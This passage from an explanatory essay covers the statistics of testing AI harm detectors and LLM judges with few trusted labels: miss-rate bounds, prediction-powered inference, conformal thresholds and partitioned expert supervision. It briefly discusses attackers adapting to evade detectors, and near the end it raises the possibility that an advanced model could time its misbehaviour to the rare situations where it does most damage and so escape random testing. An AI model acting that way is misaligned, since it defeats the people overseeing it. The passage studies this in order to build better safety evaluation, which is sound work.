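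Attackers may quickly find inputs that the detector misses. If each new attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers who learn from failed attempts could need far fewer. Measuring *D* on last month's traffic doesn't help, because the attacker can change the traffic after the measurement. Training a language model against a reward model creates a similar problem, because the training itself searches for answers that the reward model overrates.

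Experiments support this reasoning. In the Gemini study, every detector missed around 1% or more of a set of known attacks, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Fomin cites research in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences, and warns that a detector can do well on unseen datasets and still be easy to evade. Developers therefore need to test a detector against people or models trying to evade it, as well as on new datasets.

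## Measuring reliability with few trusted labels

A developer needs trusted labels from current traffic to measure how well a detector works in use. With a few hundred of these labels, the developer can learn a lot about common events but very little about rare ones.

### How many harmful cases a test needs

A detector with a true miss rate of *m* catches all *n* verified harmful cases in a test with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. If it does catch them all, a developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any miss rate that makes this probability less than 5%. Since 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%, a test with 59 harmful cases and no misses is enough to show that the miss rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 cases. When there are no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is approximately 3/*n*.

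If 0.1% of cases are harmful, finding 299 harmful cases by random sampling takes about 299,000 checks, which would cost about $30 million at the attorneys' rate of $100 a check.

Many good detectors also fail small tests. A detector that truly misses 2% of harmful cases has only a 30% chance of catching all 59. Larger tests can allow a few misses and still support the same conclusion, as the table shows.

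| Misses allowed | Harmful cases needed to show a miss rate below 5% | Chance that a detector with a 2% miss rate passes | Harmful cases needed to show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 44% | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 55% | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 63% | 773 |

These figures assume that the labels are right. If 2% of the "harmful" test cases are really harmless, a perfect detector will appear to miss about six of 299 and fail the test. More raters per case would reduce such errors but leave money for fewer cases. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, simulated this trade-off with data on toxicity and chatbot safety. They found that the usual one to five raters per case were often too few, and that capturing the range of human opinion often took more than ten. If the aim was only to compare a model with the majority verdict, adding cases helped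 more than adding raters. With the right balance of cases and raters, about 1,000 ratings in total could give reproducible results.

### Sampling by score

Experts find harmful cases much faster if they check the requests that the detector scores highest. Suppose a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones, and the detector flags 10,000 requests, of which 900 are harmful. Checking 1,000 flagged requests would turn up about 90 harmful ones, compared with about one among 1,000 random requests.

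But experts can't find what the detector misses by checking flagged requests. Suppose they also check 1,000 of the 990,000 unflagged requests and find nothing harmful. The rate of harm there could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean almost 3,000 missed requests and a recall of only 23%. To show that recall is at least 80%, experts would have to check about 13,200 unflagged requests and find nothing harmful. That is far fewer than 299,000 checks, but unflagged requests would still account for most of the checking.

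Experts can check more of the requests that score just below the threshold, but as in active learning, every request still needs some chance of selection. When calculating totals, the developer then has to weight each checked request by the number of requests it represents. In the example, one harmful request among the 1,000 unflagged requests checked would represent 990 requests and double the estimated harm.

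Another option is to look for harm without using the detector's score. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) did this to test an LLM judge of medical answers. Clinicians had found too few unsafe answers to measure the judge's recall, so the researchers collected 72 answers to cases with degraded information and to prompts that forced the model to commit to an answer. They selected these without using the judge's verdicts, so answers the judge missed were as likely to be included as those it caught. With one divergent rater excluded, the judge caught all seven unsafe answers. By the formula above, this shows only that its recall on unsafe answers of this kind is at least 65%.

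### Prediction-powered inference

A developer may also want to know what share of a chatbot's answers are harmful. An LLM judge can label every answer, but its raw count can be badly wrong. On another set of 120 answers in the medical study, the judge called 44% unsafe, while the majority of human reviewers called 6.7% unsafe.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small verified sample to correct the judge's count. Their estimate of an average is

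judge's average on all *N* cases + average of (expert's label − judge's label) on the *n* verified cases.

Suppose the judge flags 4% of a million answers. On 400 verified answers, it wrongly flags five and misses one, so the average correction is (1 − 5)/400, or −1 percentage point, and the corrected estimate is 3%.

The method needs no assumption about how the judge makes its mistakes. It does assume that the verified cases come from the same source as the rest, and that nobody used them to train the judge. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

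√(Var(judge − expert)/*n* + Var(judge)/*N*).

With a million judge labels, the second term is negligible, so the precision depends on how often the judge and the expert disagree. At a 3% base rate, 400 expert labels alone give a standard error of 0.85 points. If the judge and the expert disagree on 12 of the 400, with as many false alarms as misses, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.87 points, so the judge's million labels add nothing. If they disagree on four, two in each direction, the standard error falls to 0.5 points, which would take about 1,160 expert labels to match without the judge.

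The judge therefore helps only if it disagrees with the expert less often than harm occurs, which is hard to achieve when harm is rare. The judge from earlier sections, with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, disagrees with experts on 5% of cases when 1% of cases are harmful. With 400 checks, adding its labels would raise the standard error from 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the judge less weight when it is less accurate. They start from the expert labels' own average and add

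*λ* × (judge's average on all cases − judge's average on the verified cases).

Setting *λ* to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value can be estimated from the data, and using it is essentially never worse than using the expert labels alone. In the example with 12 disagreements, the best *λ* is about 0.48 and the standard error is 0.75 points. For the judge with a 5% false positive rate, the best *λ* at a 1% base rate is 0.15, and the 400 checks then give about the same precision as 460 checks without the judge. If half the cases were harmful, the same judge would make the 400 checks as precise as about 1,450 without it.

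Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, the savings were even smaller. The limit applies when a developer uses last year's judge to test a new and better detector.

### Correcting for the judge's flip rates

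A developer can instead estimate the judge's flip rates on the verified cases and solve for the base rate:

base rate = (share that the judge flags − *ρ*₋)/(1 − *ρ*₊ − *ρ*₋).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples this correction is always less precise than prediction-powered inference, unless the judge is perfect. It also proves that no method that uses only the judge's yes-or-no verdicts and the expert labels is more precise than prediction-powered inference with the best *λ*.

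They tested the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, using a tenth of the votes as trusted labels. The 90% confidence intervals for a model's win rate were 76–96 percentage points wide with the flip-rate correction, 35–44 with the original prediction-powered method and 27–30 with the tuned one. Each test had only 41 to 49 trusted labels, but by the standard formula those labels alone would give an interval about 24–26 points wide. So the judges seem to have added nothing, and they predicted the votes only modestly better than chance.

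Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, defend the flip-rate correction because it still works when the base rate changes. Suppose half the verified set is harmful, but only 1% of real traffic is. The usual judge flags 5.85% of the traffic. It flags 47.5% of the verified set, which is 2.5 points too low, so prediction-powered inference adds 2.5 points to the traffic figure and estimates 8.35%. The flip-rate correction gives (5.85% − 5%)/0.85, which is the correct 1%. The correction works only if the flip rates are the same in both sets, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that they can differ between models.

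Lee and colleagues also work out when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than using the same number of expert labels directly. If the judge is equally accurate on both classes and labels unlimited cases, it must be at least 85% accurate even when half the cases are harmful. A judge with 95% accuracy helps only if between about 6% and 94% of cases are harmful. If only 1% are harmful, the judge must be about 99% accurate. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

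The same problem affects safety certification. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. The test calculates the share of answers the judge would flag if the model were exactly at the limit, then lowers that cut-off to allow for uncertainty in the flip rates. With the usual judge and a 2% limit, the share is 5% + 0.85 × 2%, or 6.7%, and with 400 expert checks the cut-off falls to about 4.9%. Since the judge flags 5% of harmless answers, even a model that never produced a harmful answer would usually fail. Yet 149 expert checks that found no harmful answers would be enough to certify the model without the judge.

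In experiments by Feng and colleagues, their method beat direct testing when the judge was accurate, but prediction-powered methods usually did better than both. They prefer their method because it shows what kind of mistakes the judge makes, which helps a developer choose a better judge. They note that the method's normal approximations may be inaccurate when failures are rare.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

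*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* shows how to measure a model's accuracy from partial answers like the cardiologist's, which only rule out a wrong option.

Each question has *K* options, each with its own expert. The developer picks an expert at random and asks whether that expert's option is correct. A "yes" identifies the correct option, while a "no" rules out one wrong option. Because the developer picks the expert at random, each wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out.

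When the model is wrong, its answer is therefore the ruled-out option with probability 1/(*K* − 1). When it is right, this never happens. If *r* is the share of questions on which the model's answer is the ruled-out one, then *r* = (1 − accuracy)/(*K* − 1), which gives

accuracy = 1 − (*K* − 1) × *r*.

For example, if experts rule out the model's answer on 20 of 300 questions with four options, *r* is 6.7% and the estimated accuracy is 80%.

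A partial answer contains less information than a full one. Matching the precision of one full answer takes 1 + (*K* − 2)/accuracy partial ones, which is 3.5 in this example. With 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time, it takes 71. This problem arose in the study when a model sorted Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. Even with 15 partial answers for every full one, the partial answers gave a standard error of 16 points, compared with 7 for the full ones.

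Combining the estimates from full and partial answers, with more weight on the more precise one, gave more precise results. On medical abstracts, the standard error was 0.96 points with full answers alone and 0.73 with both. The researchers also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for better AI agents, and the agents it found beat manually designed ones on three benchmarks. In all these tests, the researchers generated the partial answers from known correct ones, so the results don't show how well real experts would do.

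The random choice of expert is essential. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and experts choose for themselves which option to rule out. If they always pick the least plausible one, and the model gives that option on only 2% of questions, the formula gives an accuracy of 94%.

Labels that only rule out a category could help test a detector that assigns each harmful request to one of many categories, because a chemist could rule out chemical weapons without knowing which other category applies. Such labels add nothing when the only options are harmful and harmless, because ruling out one reveals the other.

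### Thresholds with a guaranteed miss rate

Trusted labels can also be used to set a detector's threshold so that its miss rate stays below a chosen limit. Conformal methods do this without assuming anything about how good the detector is. The version in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), applied to *n* verified harmful cases, picks the highest threshold for which

(misses + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*,

where *α* is the highest acceptable miss rate. With 99 harmful cases and a limit of 5%, this allows four misses, so the developer sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score.

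The proof uses only the order of the scores. If the next harmful case comes from the same source as the 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The detector misses it only if it takes one of the lowest five places, which has a probability of 5%. The same guarantee holds for a poor detector, but its threshold will be so low that it flags many harmless cases.

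The smallest limit that *n* cases can support is 1/(*n* + 1), so a 5% limit needs at least 19 harmful cases and a 1% limit needs 99. These numbers are lower than the 59 and 299 given earlier because the guarantee is weaker. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that it averages over both the next case and the verified cases the developer happened to draw. If many developers each drew 19 cases and set the threshold at the lowest score, their miss rates would average 5%, but 38% of the developers would have a rate above that. With 99 cases and the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, the average would also be 5%, and 44% would have a rate above it.

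To be 95% confident that this particular threshold's miss rate is below 5%, the developer with 99 cases must set it at the second-lowest score. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes a method of this type, the Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm. With the threshold at the lowest score, this guarantee requires at least 59 cases, the same number as before. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) recommends this stricter guarantee when a single violation would have serious consequences and there are enough verified cases.

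The choice of error rate also matters. *CORA* (2026) sets a threshold for AI agents that operate phone apps, and gives the example of limiting harmful actions to 1% on average. When harm is rare, this limit may be met without blocking anything, as may a limit on overall error. A limit on the miss rate avoids this problem, but the developer needs verified harmful actions to set the threshold.

An overall limit on the miss rate can also hide a serious weakness. If a tenth of harmful requests are stories, a detector that misses half of the stories and catches everything else has an overall miss rate of 5%. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) instead sets separate thresholds for different parts of an AI agent's tool calls. Each group then needs enough verified cases of its own, and the developer has to pool groups that have too few or block their risky cases.

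The basic conformal guarantee also holds only for error rates that move in one direction as the threshold changes. The miss rate does, but the share of flags that are wrong may go up and down. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves that for measures that go up and down, the error can exceed the limit by an amount that grows with √(ln *m*/*n*), where *m* is the number of thresholds considered.

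All these guarantees assume that the verified cases and the cases in use come from the same source. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that this may not be true in practice. If attackers start writing their requests as stories, a threshold set on last year's requests has no guarantee on the new ones, unless last year's requests include enough stories to reweight.

### Using the same labels twice

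A developer who sets a threshold to allow four misses in 99 cases can't report 4% as a measured miss rate, because they chose the threshold to produce that figure. They need new cases to estimate the miss rate independently.

Choosing between detectors causes a similar problem. A detector that misses 5% of harmful cases has a 4.8% chance of passing the 59-case test. If a developer tries 20 such detectors and their mistakes are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass.

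Feng and colleagues recommend using a separate set of labels to choose an LLM judge. If that is impossible, they recommend a Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error probability by the number of candidates. For 20 detectors, this lowers the allowed error probability from 5% to 0.25%, and the test needs 117 harmful cases instead of 59. That is one fewer than two separate sets of 59 would need, but as with the earlier bounds, the developer has to fix the list of detectors before seeing any results.

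Labels used to train a model pose the same problem for prediction-powered inference, because the model will seem more accurate on them than it is. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) avoid this by dividing the labels into groups. They train a model on all but one group and measure its errors on the group left out. They repeat this for each group, so every label contributes to both training and correction, but never for the same model. They found that this consistently gave more precise results than permanently setting some labels aside.

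### Guarantees that hold in most cases

Even a perfect test of this kind can only put an upper bound on how often a system fails. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* agenda points out that many proposed safety methods have the same limitation. They would guarantee a property such as honesty in all but a share *ε* of cases, but in some uses a single error could cause large-scale harm.

If an AI agent takes 10,000 consequential actions a day and *ε* is 0.1%, it fails about ten times a day. For the chance of any failure in a million actions to be at most 1%, *ε* would have to be about one in 100 million. Showing this by checking random actions would take about 300 million checks with no failures. Nobody can realistically collect that many trusted labels, so the evidence has to come from something other than random checks.

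UK AISI warns that a sufficiently advanced model could also control when its failures happen, whereas standard learning theory treats them as scattered randomly over the data. Suppose a model behaves badly only in the one situation in 10,000 where it can do the most damage. A test of 299 random cases would miss this behaviour 97% of the time, and the average harm from ordinary errors would be a poor estimate of the harm it causes.

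UK AISI discusses several possible responses, all of which still need research:

- **Continued training.** Developers can keep training a system on the cases it meets in use, which reduces the effect of distribution shift. The guarantees for this kind of training limit the average error over time. If total mistakes grow with the square root of the number of actions, a million actions would still include about 1,000 mistakes.
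- **Checking proposed actions.** The system could propose actions and learn from feedback on them before it carries any out. A mistake would then cause no harm if the check caught it.
- **Abstention.** The system could decline to act when it is unsure or when an action might be unsafe. This reduces risk if failures are concentrated in those cases, but the overseer then learns less about exactly the inputs that are hardest to judge. An open question is whether a system can abstain and still guarantee that the overseer learns as much as possible.
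- **Averaging.** Developers could combine many outputs so that no single one decides what happens. As with a panel of LLM judges, this helps much less if the outputs share the same mistakes.
- **Limiting the damage.** Developers could restrict what a system is able to do in the cases where it fails. This is the only one of these approaches that doesn't depend on making failures rarer or catching them in time.
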